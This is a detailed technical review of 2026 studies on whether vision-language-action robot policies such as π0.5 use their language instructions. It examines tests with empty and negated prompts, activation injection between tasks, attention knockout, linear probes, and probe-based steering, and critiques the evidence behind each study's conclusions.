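$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

$H(\ell \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image, and it limits how much more the action can add about the instruction. If each scene belongs to a single task, it is zero, and the instruction adds no information about the actions in the data beyond what the image provides. At the start of a Goal episode, with ten equally likely tasks, it is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

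The bound does not imply Lian and colleagues' conclusion that policies trained on such data degenerate into vision-only policies. When the image and instruction carry the same information, training does not favor either one, so a policy could rely on either or on a mixture. The experiment shows that the instructions were unnecessary for most of these tasks, but it does not show that a policy trained with instructions ignores them.

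One of Lian and colleagues' own experiments suggests that such a policy does use the words. They trained the same architecture with and without instructions on two large collections of real-robot recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, then tested it in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings. They call the training losses comparable, although the loss was 0.13 with images alone and 0.08 with instructions, a difference of about 60%. In SimplerEnv, the image-only policy almost never succeeded, while the policy trained with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of trials. Cues such as lighting or background may have identified the task in the recordings but not in the simulator, where the instructions were still of the same kind.

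The remedy in *LangForce* relies on the causal mask. Lian and colleagues add 64 learned tokens to the input and pass only these tokens' vectors to the action expert. If the tokens are placed between the image and the instruction, they cannot attend to the instruction, and the expert learns what people usually do in such a scene. Placing them after the instruction lets them attend to both. An additional training objective rewards vectors that make the instruction easier to predict than it is from the image alone. The success rate in SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. This is weak evidence of better instruction following, because the four test tasks use different objects and can be told apart from the image alone.

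### Requesting a different task in a familiar scene

A policy that has learned one task in a scene might repeat it when asked for another. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this with LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that keeps LIBERO's layouts but requests a different, feasible task. They scored each episode against both the requested task and the task the policy had learned in that scene. The second score helps explain failures on the requested task. Such a failure could be due to a lack of skill, but a robot that completes the learned task instead was capable of acting and did the wrong thing.

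π0.5 went for the requested target in 30.8% of episodes and completed the requested task in 13.2%. It completed the old task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task in 78.6%.

Fang and colleagues then tried to strengthen the instruction's influence without teaching the policy anything new about the tasks. Their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, computes one movement with the instruction and one without it, then amplifies the difference. Suppose the policy would move 2 centimetres left without an instruction and 1 centimetre left when told to pick up the banana on the right. The instruction has shifted the movement 1 centimetre to the right, and the method shifts it further right.

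With this method, π0.5 went for the requested target in 40.5% of episodes. This rose to 46.3% when a separately trained image-only policy supplied the movement without an instruction, and success on the requested task rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. In both versions, the robot's only information about the request comes from π0.5's own response to the words, so π0.5 must already have been adjusting its movements in the right direction, but often by too little to overcome the habit associated with the scene.

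Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 with the instruction randomly removed from some training examples, a common way to prepare image generators for this kind of guidance. On the Spatial part of LIBERO-CF, this policy went for the requested target in only 9.5% of episodes, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary π0.5. This fits the argument about redundant inputs, since relying on the picture is safer when it always identifies the task and the instruction is sometimes missing.

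They also fine-tuned π0.5 for a physical Franka arm, using 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each of two others. In a scene with three identical white cups, the common task was to take the middle one. When asked for the left or right cup, the policy went for the correct one in 20% and 30% of trials, respectively. More demonstrations of the rare tasks helped, though unevenly. With zero, one and two demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded at putting a cup in a basket in 0, 2 and 8 of 10 trials, and at taking the right-hand cup in 0, 3 and 2. The demonstrations also gave the policy practice at the movement, so the improvement does not come only from better understanding of the instruction.

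### Empty and altered prompts

Grant and colleagues took policies trained with instructions and removed the instruction only at test time. They compared π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5 with two smaller policies, X-VLA (1 billion parameters) and SmolVLA (450 million). Each cell below gives the success rate in per cent with the correct instruction, then with an empty instruction (a null prompt).

| Policy | Object | Goal | Spatial | Long |
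|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0 → 31.6 | 92.6 → 5.8 | 91.0 → 55.0 | 86.4 → 56.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 → 96.0 | 98.0 → 12.0 | 92.0 → 58.0 | – |
| X-VLA | 100.0 → 60.0 | 94.0 → 10.0 | 98.0 → 48.0 | 87.6 → 28.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 → 70.0 | 97.0 → 0.0 | – | 83.0 → 67.0 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 → 0.0 | – | – | – |

On Goal, no policy did much better than the 10% that guessing would give because, as with the image-only policy, only the words distinguish these tasks. A prompt of meaningless function words, with as many tokens as the real instruction, had a similar effect. π0.5 succeeded in 12 of 150 Goal episodes with this prompt, compared with 139 of 150 with the true instruction. The failures on Goal are therefore not just due to missing tokens.

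The Object column is harder to explain. The picture identifies the task there, and Lian and colleagues' image-only policy reached 99.6% on the suite, but success with an empty prompt ranged from 96% for OpenVLA-OFT to zero for SmolVLA. π0.5 and SmolVLA still had all the information they needed without the instruction. Either they had come to depend on the words anyway, or the empty prompt disrupted them because it was unlike anything in training. SmolVLA's failures look like disruption. In a small test, it succeeded in 11 of 12 trials with the true instruction, but failed all 12 with an empty prompt, all 12 with a single token and all 12 with nonsense.

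The same architecture, SmolVLA, behaved quite differently after training on MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark of 50 tabletop tasks. Removing the instruction lowered its success rate only from 85% to 82% on the easy tasks, but from 62% to 41% on the hard ones. Grant and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguity, but a hard task isn't necessarily ambiguous, and a policy that barely manages a task may be easier to disrupt. The comparison between Goal and Object is cleaner because their benchmark's design determines which tasks share a scene.

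The π0.5 and SmolVLA figures on LIBERO come from 500 episodes per suite, but every episode of a task began from the same layout, so each suite covers only ten starting scenes, each repeated 50 times. A smaller test of π0.5 with five seeds per task gave 22% on Object, 6% on Goal and 62% on Spatial, so the differences between suites do not depend on using a single layout per task.

Testing a policy with an empty prompt shows whether it needs some instruction, but not whether it uses the instruction's meaning. Grant and colleagues therefore also gave π0.5 prompts with "do not" before the task. It performed the task in 29 of 30 episodes (96.7%), compared with 86.7% for the ordinary instruction in the same run. With so few episodes, the difference between the two rates means little, but the policy clearly did not follow the negation. The negated prompt still contains the whole of a familiar instruction,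 and the policy had little chance to learn negation because the robot's demonstrations show people doing tasks rather than refraining from them.

In another test, Grant and colleagues changed only the name of the object and recorded where the gripper ended up. The name had no significant effect on the final position in Object (220 episodes, p = 0.247), Goal (180 episodes, p = 0.973) or Spatial (60 episodes, p = 0.067). They conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to start a task but does not use the name to determine where to move.

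The scene alone cannot explain the results on Goal, where the tasks begin from the same picture and π0.5 completes 92.6% of them, so something in the instruction must direct the arm. The policy may recognise the trained sentence as a whole, in which case changing one noun is not enough to change the movement. Experiments later in 2026 tested whether instructions act as cues for trained movements.

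### The prompt inside the network

When a policy does not act on an instruction, the network may have lost the instruction, or it may still be present in the activations. Grant and colleagues trained linear classifiers on activations late in the network to identify the category of prompt, such as correct, empty or negated. Accuracy was 99.3% in π0.5's backbone. They write that it exceeds 99% in every policy that takes instructions, but their summary of the probes gives a prompt-classification figure only for π0.5. For OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5, the summary instead reports how accurately probes identified the task (97.7–100% and 100%, respectively), which they can often do from the picture alone.

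The 99.3% is also weak evidence that the activations represent a goal, because a classifier can tell these prompts apart by their wording alone. An empty prompt differs from a full sentence in length and in nearly every token, and "do not" adds words that no ordinary instruction contains. When classifiers had to identify the goal itself, accuracy in π0.5's backbone peaked at 76.4%, at layer 13.

Huang and colleagues (2026) observed that a fine-tuned π0.5 failed on a physical robot when objects moved, and blamed drift in the visual encoder. Grant and colleagues use the prompt result to argue that grounding is intact, so the fault must lie later, in the part that generates the action. But a probe that distinguishes an empty prompt from a full one tests only whether information about the text reached the activations being probed. The visual encoder could have drifted even if the prompt remained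 readable.

### A claim that changed between versions

The finding that policies ignore their instructions was much stronger when it first appeared. In a March 2026 workshop abstract based on about 25,000 rollouts, Grant and colleagues stated that null prompts alone reach baseline success (p > 0.24 compared with correct prompts) and described the language pathway as "read but not used". The first full version of the paper, also from March, listed π0.5's response to language as independent of the suite, but it already reported that X-VLA collapsed on Goal without its instruction.

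The October revision of the paper draws on more than 420,000 rollouts and gives the figures in the table above. For π0.5 on Goal with an empty prompt, the original version reported baseline success, but the revision reports 5.8%. The evidence supports the revision's claim that how much a policy needs its instruction depends on the task and the policy. Lian and colleagues' image-only policy independently shows the same collapse on Goal, and so does Li's earlier test of π0, which succeeded in 16% of Goal episodes when spaces replaced the words. The original claim is also doubtful because a policy given an empty prompt and an identical starting picture has no information about which of ten tasks is wanted. It could not reach baseline success on Goal unless the request leaked in by another route. A p-value above 0.24 means only that a test failed to detect a difference, which is not evidence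 that the two rates are equal.

The revised paper still overstates its case when it concludes that policies use the prompt only if the scene leaves the goal open. In Object the scene settles the goal, yet without the prompt π0.5 loses almost two thirds of its successes and SmolVLA loses all of them. The paper's figures show only that the prompt is indispensable when tasks share a scene, and that elsewhere its importance varies between policies and even between training runs of the same architecture.

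### Blocking attention between words and actions

Removing the instruction affects every part of the network at once. Attention knockout is more selective. A researcher chooses a group of receiving tokens, a group of source tokens $B$ and some layers, and prevents the first group from attending to the second there. The attention mask $M(i)$ of each receiving token $i$ then no longer includes the tokens in $B$:

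$$M(i) \;\rightarrow\; M(i) \setminus B.$$

The attention weights on the blocked tokens become zero, and the softmax redistributes their share among the remaining tokens. Everything else in the network runs as before. If the movement is ruined when action tokens are blocked from attending to image tokens, but hardly changes when they are blocked from attending to instruction tokens, the direct route from image to action matters more than the direct route from instruction to action.

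Shi and colleagues applied this technique to π0.5 and OpenVLA in *VLA-Trace* (May 2026). They combined it with kernel alignment, a measure of how similar two sets of activations are, and followed both policies across training checkpoints. They found that π0.5 had a concentrated visual route to the action, whereas OpenVLA used image and text more evenly. Grant and colleagues summarise the study as showing that the policies can relate their actions to the visible scene but struggle to follow instructions in detail.

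The attention masks of π0.5 and OpenVLA would produce a difference of this kind even if both models used language equally, so the difference doesn't show that π0.5 uses it less. In OpenVLA, image tokens cannot attend to the instruction, so the instruction can reach the action only through the text tokens. In π0.5 they can attend to it, and by the middle of the network, the vector at an image patch may encode that the patch shows the object to pick up. An action token that attends to that patch then receives information from the instruction indirectly. Cutting the direct connection from text to action leaves this indirect path open.

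Grant and colleagues found such mixing in X-VLA, whose encoder also lets images and words attend to each other. When they replaced the instruction with filler and tried to restore the goal by editing activations, they had to edit the image tokens as well as the text tokens, because both carried information from the instruction. Separating the two routes in π0.5 would also require blocking the image tokens from attending to the instruction, starting at the first layer, and testing the policy on Goal. If the policy still chose the right task, the direct route from text to action would be sufficient. If it failed only when both routes were blocked, either route alone would be sufficient.

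## Replaying one task's activations in another scene, 2026

Removing an instruction or blocking attention takes information away from a policy. Grant and colleagues also tested adding information, by giving a policy the activations it had produced during a different task. They wanted to know whether the action expert's activations represent something general, such as "pick up the cup", that applies wherever the cup is, or one particular path of the arm.

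### Recording task A and replaying it during task B

The method, activation injection, is activation patching repeated at every timestep of an episode. In the main experiment, π0.5 first performs task A with the correct instruction while the researchers record the outputs of layers 16 and 17 of the action expert. Then the robot starts task B. At every timestep $t$, the researchers overwrite the outputs of those two layers with the recording from the same timestep of task A:

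$$h^{B}_{t,\ell} \leftarrow h^{A}_{t,\ell}, \qquad \ell \in \{16, 17\}.$$

Grant and colleagues overwrite the vectors of the 50 action tokens, while the backbone still processes the live camera images and the prompt. If task B lasts longer than the recording, the policy continues on its own, which they report happened in fewer than 5% of episodes.

They then compare the movement with ordinary runs of both tasks. Let $a_t$ be the action under injection, and $a^A_t$ and $a^B_t$ the actions at the same timestep of the ordinary runs. The comparison uses the cosine, which is 1 for two actions in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles:

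$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a^A_t) - \cos(a_t, a^B_t).$$

Suppose the arm moves left in task A and forward in task B, so the two ordinary actions are (−1, 0) and (0, 1). If the injected policy moves by (−0.8, 0.6), its cosine is 0.8 with task A and 0.6 with task B. $\Delta_t$ is 0.2, which counts in favour of task A. If the arm moves exactly diagonally, $\Delta_t$ is zero and the comparison is a tie. The override rate leaves out all ties, meaning all differences of at most $\tau = 0.05$:

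$$\text{override rate} = P\big(\Delta_t > \tau \,\big|\, |\Delta_t| > \tau\big).$$

The formula scores single timesteps, but the paper reports the results as shares of episodes. A second rate is the share of all comparisons, ties included, with $\Delta_t > 0$.

| Policy | Episodes | Override rate without ties | Tie-inclusive rate | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
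| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% (by hand velocity) | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

How one treats ties, the comparisons that show no clear preference, makes almost no difference for π0.5, because only 0.3% of its comparisons are ties. For X-VLA, about 60% are ties and almost all the rest favour task A, so the override rate is 99.8% if ties are excluded and about 40% if they are included. A tie isn't evidence for or against an override, since two tasks may call for the same movement at some stage. Grant and colleagues also scored X-VLA by the velocity of the robot's hand. By that measure, 32.7% of comparisons were ties and the rate including them was 52.8%, so the rate excluding them could be no higher than 78%.

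The choice of measure matters even more for GR00T N1.5. The direction of the action vector resembled task A in 57.0% of episodes, but hand velocity did so in only 6.7% of a smaller set of 180 episodes. The action vector also includes rotation and the gripper, which may account for some of the gap. The 57.0% is an average of 85.6% on the Goal suite, 52.2% on Object and 33.3% on Long.

SmolVLA's 52.1% combines two experiments. Injection into the action expert gave 78.6%, and injection into the backbone gave 25.6%. The expert figure is the one to compare with π0.5, but the comparison is uneven because in SmolVLA the researchers overwrote only what each layer's MLP adds to the residual stream, leaving earlier layers' contributions in place. SmolVLA's lower rate may therefore come from a weaker intervention rather than a different kind of policy.

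### How closely the robot follows task A

An episode counts towards the override rate if the movement resembles task A more than task B, even if it resembles neither closely. In a later experiment with π0.5, all 35 episodes with full injection counted as task A, but their average cosine with task A was only 0.55. For comparison, uninjected runs of task B had an average cosine of 0.90 with another run of the same task.

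Grant and colleagues also played the recording back with its timesteps in random order. The override rate was still 87%, compared with 100% in the original order. In copies of π0.5 that they fine-tuned, the rate with shuffled recordings was 70% to 83%. A shuffled recording no longer has the steps of task A in order, so a high override rate alone cannot show that the robot carried out the task.

Better evidence comes from dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of whole paths while allowing for differences in speed. By this measure, the hand's path was closer to task A in 90.7% of 270 Goal episodes and 86.4% of 44 Spatial episodes, but in only 45.8% of 24 LIBERO-10 episodes. The researchers attribute the LIBERO-10 result to injected episodes that ended early and so looked more like the shorter of the two paths.

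### Random activations and partial doses

Overwriting activations might push a policy into some familiar movement regardless of what replaces them. To test this, Grant and colleagues replaced the recording with random vectors of the same length at the same layers. In 50 Goal episodes, 22% of the movements resembled task A, 42% resembled task B and 36% were ties. In a larger run of 200 episodes, 45.5% leaned towards task A, close to the 50% expected by chance. The random vectors reduced success at task B from 95% to 30% on Goal and from 92% to zero on Object, but they did not send the arm towards task A. The content of the recording therefore redirects the movement.

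The comparison with random vectors also answers a common worry about patching, that it puts the policy in a state it would never reach by itself. The injected activations were unusual. At layer 16, only 0.4% of them fell within the range that covers 95% of ordinary activations. But the random vectors were at least as unusual, and they had no such effect.

The researchers then blended the recording with the live activations, using $(1-\alpha)h^B + \alpha h^A$ in place of a full replacement. They ran seven pairs of Goal tasks five times at each dose:

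| Dose α | Movement resembles task A | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0/35 | 34/35 |
| 0.25 | 4/35 | 19/35 |
| 0.5 | 34/35 | 3/35 |
| 0.75 | 35/35 | 5/35 |
| 1 | 35/35 | 4/35 |

They conclude that injection biases the movement by degrees rather than switching on a stored program all at once. However, the doses are stronger than their nominal values because the recording is blended in at layer 16 and again at layer 17, and each layer adds its update to the vector it receives. At a dose of 0.5, only about a quarter of what the live run had computed by layer 16 remains after layer 17. The sharp change between doses of 0.25 and 0.5 is roughly where the recording's share passes one half.

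### Trials on a physical robot

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without injection, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 160 of 210 trials. They used two of the tasks for injection: putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one.

When they injected the block-stacking recording while the prompt asked for the toy, the robot stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. With the tasks swapped, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it also reached for the toy first but failed to grasp it because the toy is soft. Without injection, the robot never did the task it wasn't prompted to do (0 of 24 and 0 of 25 trials), and with random vectors it did so once in 48 trials. These results are easier to interpret than the override rates because observers scored what the robot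 did.

The researchers then moved the object used in the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the position from the recording and closed its gripper without grasping anything. When two blocks were swapped, the robot stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order. Given the prompt for the recorded task without injection, the policy reached for the object in its new place.

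Grant and colleagues conclude from the simulations and robot trials that fine-tuned VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace rather than to objects. They use this to explain why success rates collapse on benchmarks that move the objects.

### Why a policy that looks would give the same result

This conclusion is doubtful because injection overwrites the expert's response to the current scene. Consider a policy that locates the apple in every new camera image and steers towards it. If its last-layer activations were recorded with the apple on the left and replayed after the apple had been moved to the right, the arm would go left, because the replay would replace the policy's response to the new image. The arm would do this even though the policy normally uses the apple's position.

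In π0.5 the overwriting is almost complete. Layer 17 is the expert's last layer (counting from 0), and *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes the final step as a linear projection from the expert's vectors to the action chunk. Nothing after layer 17 uses the camera images, so once the researchers replace that layer's output at the action tokens with the recorded output, the expert predicts the recorded velocity.

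A problem that came up on the robot confirms this. In the original run of task A, the flow-matching steps lead from the noise $x_0^A$ to the action $a^A$, so they add up to $a^A - x_0^A$. Injection replays the same steps, but from new noise $x_0^B$:

$$a = x_0^B + (a^A - x_0^A) = a^A + (x_0^B - x_0^A).$$

If the recorded run went from noise of 0.8 to a movement of −0.4, its steps add up to −1.2. Starting from noise of 0.1, the same steps lead to −1.1, almost three times the intended movement. A live expert would adjust its steps to the new starting point, but the recorded steps are fixed. Grant and colleagues measured errors of 2.18 and 3.73 on an action of size 1.03. When they reused the original noise, the output matched the action from task A exactly. All the robot trials used this correction.

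The simulations did not apply this correction. The extra noise may explain why the average cosine with task A was lower at full dose (0.55) than at half dose (0.71), where the live part of the expert could still reduce some of the error. With the correction, full injection amounts to replaying the robot's earlier motor commands, which would move the arm to the old position regardless of what the policy had learned.

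Two other results also fit this objection. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations, and the override was 54 out of 54 each time. They infer that a lack of data doesn't cause the binding. But if the experiment only replays commands, its outcome shouldn't depend on training. The second result comes from LIBERO-Goal, which supplied 1,614 episodes for π0.5. The Goal tasks share a scene, so the object of task A is still in its usual place during task B, and an arm that goes there could be heading for either the place or the object.

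The data also don't show that the activations encode coordinates. In LIBERO, π0.5 outputs changes in the hand's position, not destinations, so if the arm started five centimetres further to the right, a replay would presumably end about five centimetres further to the right. Grant and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that the movements could be tied to coordinates relative to the scene. Moving the entire simulated world would test this, but they did not try it.

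The controls rule out random disturbance and show that the last layers of the expert are enough to determine the movement. They do not show how the policy arrives at those activations without injection. In the uninjected trials on the UR10e, which bear directly on this question, the policy went to the moved object.

### Moving objects without injection

Some observations made while no injection was running favour the coordinate-bound view. After the recording ended, the UR10e repeated fragments of its trained tasks at their trained positions, although the injection had by then left it in an unusual situation. In simulation, π0.5 failed all 25 attempts at one LIBERO-10 task with one range of random seeds, but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 with the neighbouring ranges. Grant and colleagues interpret these failures as brittleness around one object layout.

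Independent tests support the description "coordinate-bound" much more for OpenVLA-OFT than for π0.5. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, moved three objects in LIBERO-Goal and recorded where the gripper first closed. π0.5 reached all targets moved by less than 20 centimetres, 55% of those moved by 20 to 30 centimetres and 24% of those moved further. OpenVLA-OFT reached only 5% of targets even when they had moved by less than 20 centimetres. The 10 to 15 centimetre shift on the UR10e is within the range where π0.5 never missed in simulation.

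π0.5 did much worse when another object stood in the old place. In that test, on LIBERO-Object, Zhang and colleagues found that it reached the requested object in only 22% of episodes. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports something similar for a fruit-picking policy, which grasped the right fruit in 3 of 18 trials after it had traded places with another object and went to the original location in the rest. However, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found that the arm followed a substitute object shifted by 10 centimetres in nine of nine rollouts, which a fixed coordinate cannot explain. The trained location clearly influences where these policies go, but π0.5 at least can also adjust to what the camera shows.

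### Goals in the backbone, movements in the expert

Grant and colleagues also claim that the backbone selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement. Part of their evidence is that failed injections into the expert make the robot reach for the wrong places, while those into the backbone tend to make it stall until time runs out. In SmolVLA, the expert had about three times the backbone's override rate. But the expert is closer to the output, so it should have a stronger effect on movement even if both parts contained the same information.

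The probes give only modest support. Linear classifiers identified the goal from π0.5's activations with these accuracies:

| | Layer 0 | Best layer | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 56.4% | 76.4% (layer 13) | 68.9% |
| Action expert | 64.0% | 66.4% (layer 9) | 62.6% |

The paper describes a gap of 14 percentage points between the backbone's best layer and the expert's last layer. The gap is 10 points between their best layers and 6 points between their last layers. At layer 0, the expert is ahead. Both parts contain information about the goal, but only in the backbone does it become much easier to read as the layers progress.

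The researchers also tested how well a probe can predict the physical state from SmolVLA's activations. They divided the probe's $R^2$ by that of a reference predictor with access to the true state. The ratio was 0.58 for the expert and 0.13 for the backbone. This difference is large, but the goal result comes from π0.5, so the evidence for the split between goal and state combines results from two different models.

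Experiments that change the backbone are more informative. In one, Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty prompt and injected backbone activations from a run with the correct instruction. This recovered 88% of the lost success on Goal, 69% on Object and 62% on Spatial, although the Spatial result could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The injected activations were computed from both the instruction and the image, so such recoveries cannot show that vision dominates, although the first version of the paper presented them as evidence that it does.

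A later experiment changed only the part of the backbone that processes the instruction. The researchers again replaced the instruction with filler made of function words, then edited the vectors at those positions, at one layer in most models and across the whole encoder block in X-VLA. The first of three edits replaced the vectors with their averages under the true instruction. The second added the average difference between the true instruction and the filler, computed separately for each position. The third averaged this difference over positions and added the same vector at every position. The table shows successes at the chosen task, on LIBERO-Object for SmolVLA and on Goal for the other models.

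| Prompt and edit | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Filler only | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler, vectors replaced | 137/150 | 44/50 | – | – | – |
| Filler, difference at each position | – | 26/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| Filler, one shared direction | 113/150 | 0/150 | – | – | – |
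| Filler, random direction | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler, edit from another task | 2/150 | 1/150 | 0/90 | 0/100 | 0/30 |

An edit restored the goal in four of the five policies, while random edits and edits from other tasks did not. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate backbone and expert. It is not very surprising that replacing the vectors early in the network works, since this comes close to putting the instruction back. The π0.5 result is more interesting because adding the same vector at every position of a meaningless prompt was enough for 113 successes in 150 episodes. SmolVLA needed a different vector at each position, so the policies do not all encode the instruction in the same form.

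The successful edits in π0.5 were at layers 2 and 5. The probe read the goal most accurately at layer 13, but edits there and at layer 9 had failed in a pilot study, so the layer with the best probe was a poor guide to where to intervene. By those layers, the information may have moved from the instruction's positions to the image tokens, which this edit doesn't change.

The researchers computed each edit from successful runs of the same task in the same scene, so it restores a goal the policy could already pursue. They did not test whether an edit can override a competing instruction.

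Grant and colleagues also looked for separate goal and movement directions inside the expert. At layer 17 of π0.5, they picked the 20 of 1,024 dimensions that best distinguished four Goal tasks, then copied only those dimensions from task A into task B for five pairs of tasks. Copying all 1,024 had reduced success at task B to zero in four of the five pairs. When they copied only 20, success stayed at 100% in three pairs and was 67% in a fourth, where both tasks involved opening something.

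They take this as evidence that the expert keeps the identity of the goal separate from the execution of the movement, but acknowledge that it doesn't show control over the goal. Even the separation is doubtful. The change may have done little harm because it affected only 2% of the dimensions. Copying 15 dimensions associated with movement did just as little harm, though it would probably have disturbed the movement if those dimensions were essential. Evidence of a separation would require one set of dimensions to change which task the robot does and the other to change how it moves, and neither did.

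Later patching results also conflict with the idea that the expert alone holds the target's position. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* found that π0.5's expert reads the backbone mainly around layers 14 to 16, and that the backbone has already computed the target's location by then.

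## Testing whether readable information is used, March to August 2026

Overwriting a layer's whole output, as Grant and colleagues did, changes all the information the layer carries. A linear probe allows a narrower test, because its weights define a direction in activation space. Researchers can move an activation along that direction until the probe's output changes, then check whether the robot behaves as if the value had changed. In 2026, one group did this successfully with features of the robot's movement, and another tried it with task progress and failed.

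### The smallest change that moves a reading

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, borrow the terms "observable" and "controllable" from control theory. A feature is observable at a layer if some function of the layer's activation gives the feature's value, and controllable if some change to the activation brings that value into a desired range. They use a linear probe as this function and call it an observer. Their features are the robot's state (the position and orientation of its hand and how far its gripper is open) and its action, which is the change in each of these.

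The paper first appeared in March 2026, and a later revision covers π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and OpenVLA. At the best layer, the observers achieved an $R^2$ of 0.81 to 1.00 for the hand's position and 0.53 to 0.99 for its orientation. Actions were harder to read, especially in recordings of real robots. The scores for position and orientation are less impressive than they look, because the three π models receive measurements of the robot's pose as input. Only OpenVLA has to infer the pose from a single image.

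In their ICML abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues called action features "poorly linearly separable" in OpenVLA, in contrast to π0.5, and attributed the difference to the models' designs. In the revision, they instead find a larger gap between simulated and real data than between architectures. They test OpenVLA only on BridgeData V2 and the other policies only on other datasets, so their results cannot separate the effect of OpenVLA's design from that of its data.

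To steer a policy, the researchers look for the smallest change $u$ that brings the reading into the range from $\zeta_{\min}$ to $\zeta_{\max}$:

$$\min_u \lVert u\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \zeta_{\min} \le w^\top(x+u)+b \le \zeta_{\max}.$$

Suppose the current reading, $\zeta = w^\top x + b$, is too low. Any change can be split into a part along $w$ and a part at right angles to it, $u = c\,w + v$ with $w^\top v = 0$. The reading rises by $w^\top u = c\lVert w\rVert^2$. The part $v$ makes the change longer without affecting the reading, so the smallest change has $v = 0$. It also stops as soon as the reading reaches $\zeta_{\min}$, which gives

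$$u = \frac{\zeta_{\min}-\zeta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

If the reading is too high, $\zeta_{\max}$ replaces $\zeta_{\min}$, and if it is already in the range, $u$ is zero. For an activation with only two entries and $w = (3, 4)$, the squared length of $w$ is 25. Raising the reading by 0.2 means adding $0.2/25 \times (3, 4) = (0.024, 0.032)$, a change of length 0.04. Changing only the first entry could also raise the reading by 0.2, but would require a larger change, of length 0.067.

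The formula guarantees only that the observer's reading falls within the range. To test whether the robot's actions also change, Buurmeijer and colleagues first pushed activations in π0 and π0-FAST along the observers' directions, one layer at a time. Stronger pushes generally produced larger changes in the six continuous parts of the action. The gripper responded less regularly.

They then steered π0.5 during tasks. In LIBERO-Spatial, they required the robot to lift the bowl by no more than 10 centimetres, or by at least 20, on the way to the plate. They report that steering made the robot obey these limits much more often and kept task success high. Clamping neurons by Häon and colleagues' method achieved about 74% compliance with the upper limit and none with the lower. Clipping the robot's commands also worked well, so enforcing a height limit doesn't require access to the activations.

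The other tests involved a choice between two ways of acting, which clipping could not easily settle. The wine-bottle test used 100 simulated rollouts per method, and the rest used 50 on a real robot arm.

| Method | Grasps wine bottle by its base | Grasps full coffee mug by its handle | Takes banana, not fork, for a blender | Takes glass bowl, not plastic, for an oven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified π0.5 | 28% | 14% | 52% | 48% |
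| Changed prompt | 40% | 46% | 40% | 62% |
| Clamped neurons | 3% | 38% | 64% | 94% |
| Smallest change along observer | 73% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The edit adds about 1% to the computing time. These results are good evidence that the policy's behaviour depends on something along the observer's direction, but what that direction represents is less certain. The researchers fitted the observers to rollouts of the unmodified policy, which already showed both behaviours in each test, so the edit only had to shift the choice between them. If the banana and the fork kept their places on the table, a direction for "banana" would be indistinguishable from a direction for "left". The paper describes no trials with the two objects swapped, and its baselines do not include a random edit of the same magnitude.

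### Weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (August 2026) objects to this notion of controllability because a changed value can pass through the later layers without changing the robot's behaviour in the right way. The paper proposes three stricter tests. All of them start with a probe $\varphi(z) = w^\top z + b$ for a feature $\zeta$, and with its average error, or risk, on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $K$ examples:

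$$R(\varphi;\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(\varphi(z_k),\,\zeta_k\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference. A feature is weakly decodable if the risk is low on new examples of the same kind as the training data. If every instruction in the data asks for the apple, a probe for the height of the requested object can pass this test by always predicting the apple's height.

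Strong decodability rules out that shortcut. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be an alteration of the input that changes the correct value, such as asking for the banana in the same scene. The test set then consists of altered inputs with their new correct values,

$$\mathcal{D}_{\mathcal{T}} = \big\{\big(z(\mathcal{T}(x_k)),\ \zeta(\mathcal{T}(x_k))\big)\big\}_{k=1}^{K},$$

and the same probe, without retraining, must have a low risk on it. The probe now has to report the height of the banana.

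Steerability concerns the policy's response. The researchers leave the input as it is and change the activation so that the probe reads what it should read for the altered input:

$$\tilde z = z + \frac{\zeta(\mathcal{T}(x))-\zeta(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

This is the same smallest change as before, with an exact target in place of a range. If $\tilde\pi_k$ is the policy's distribution of actions after the edit, and $\pi^\star_k$ its distribution when it really receives the altered input, the steerability risk is the average distance between them:

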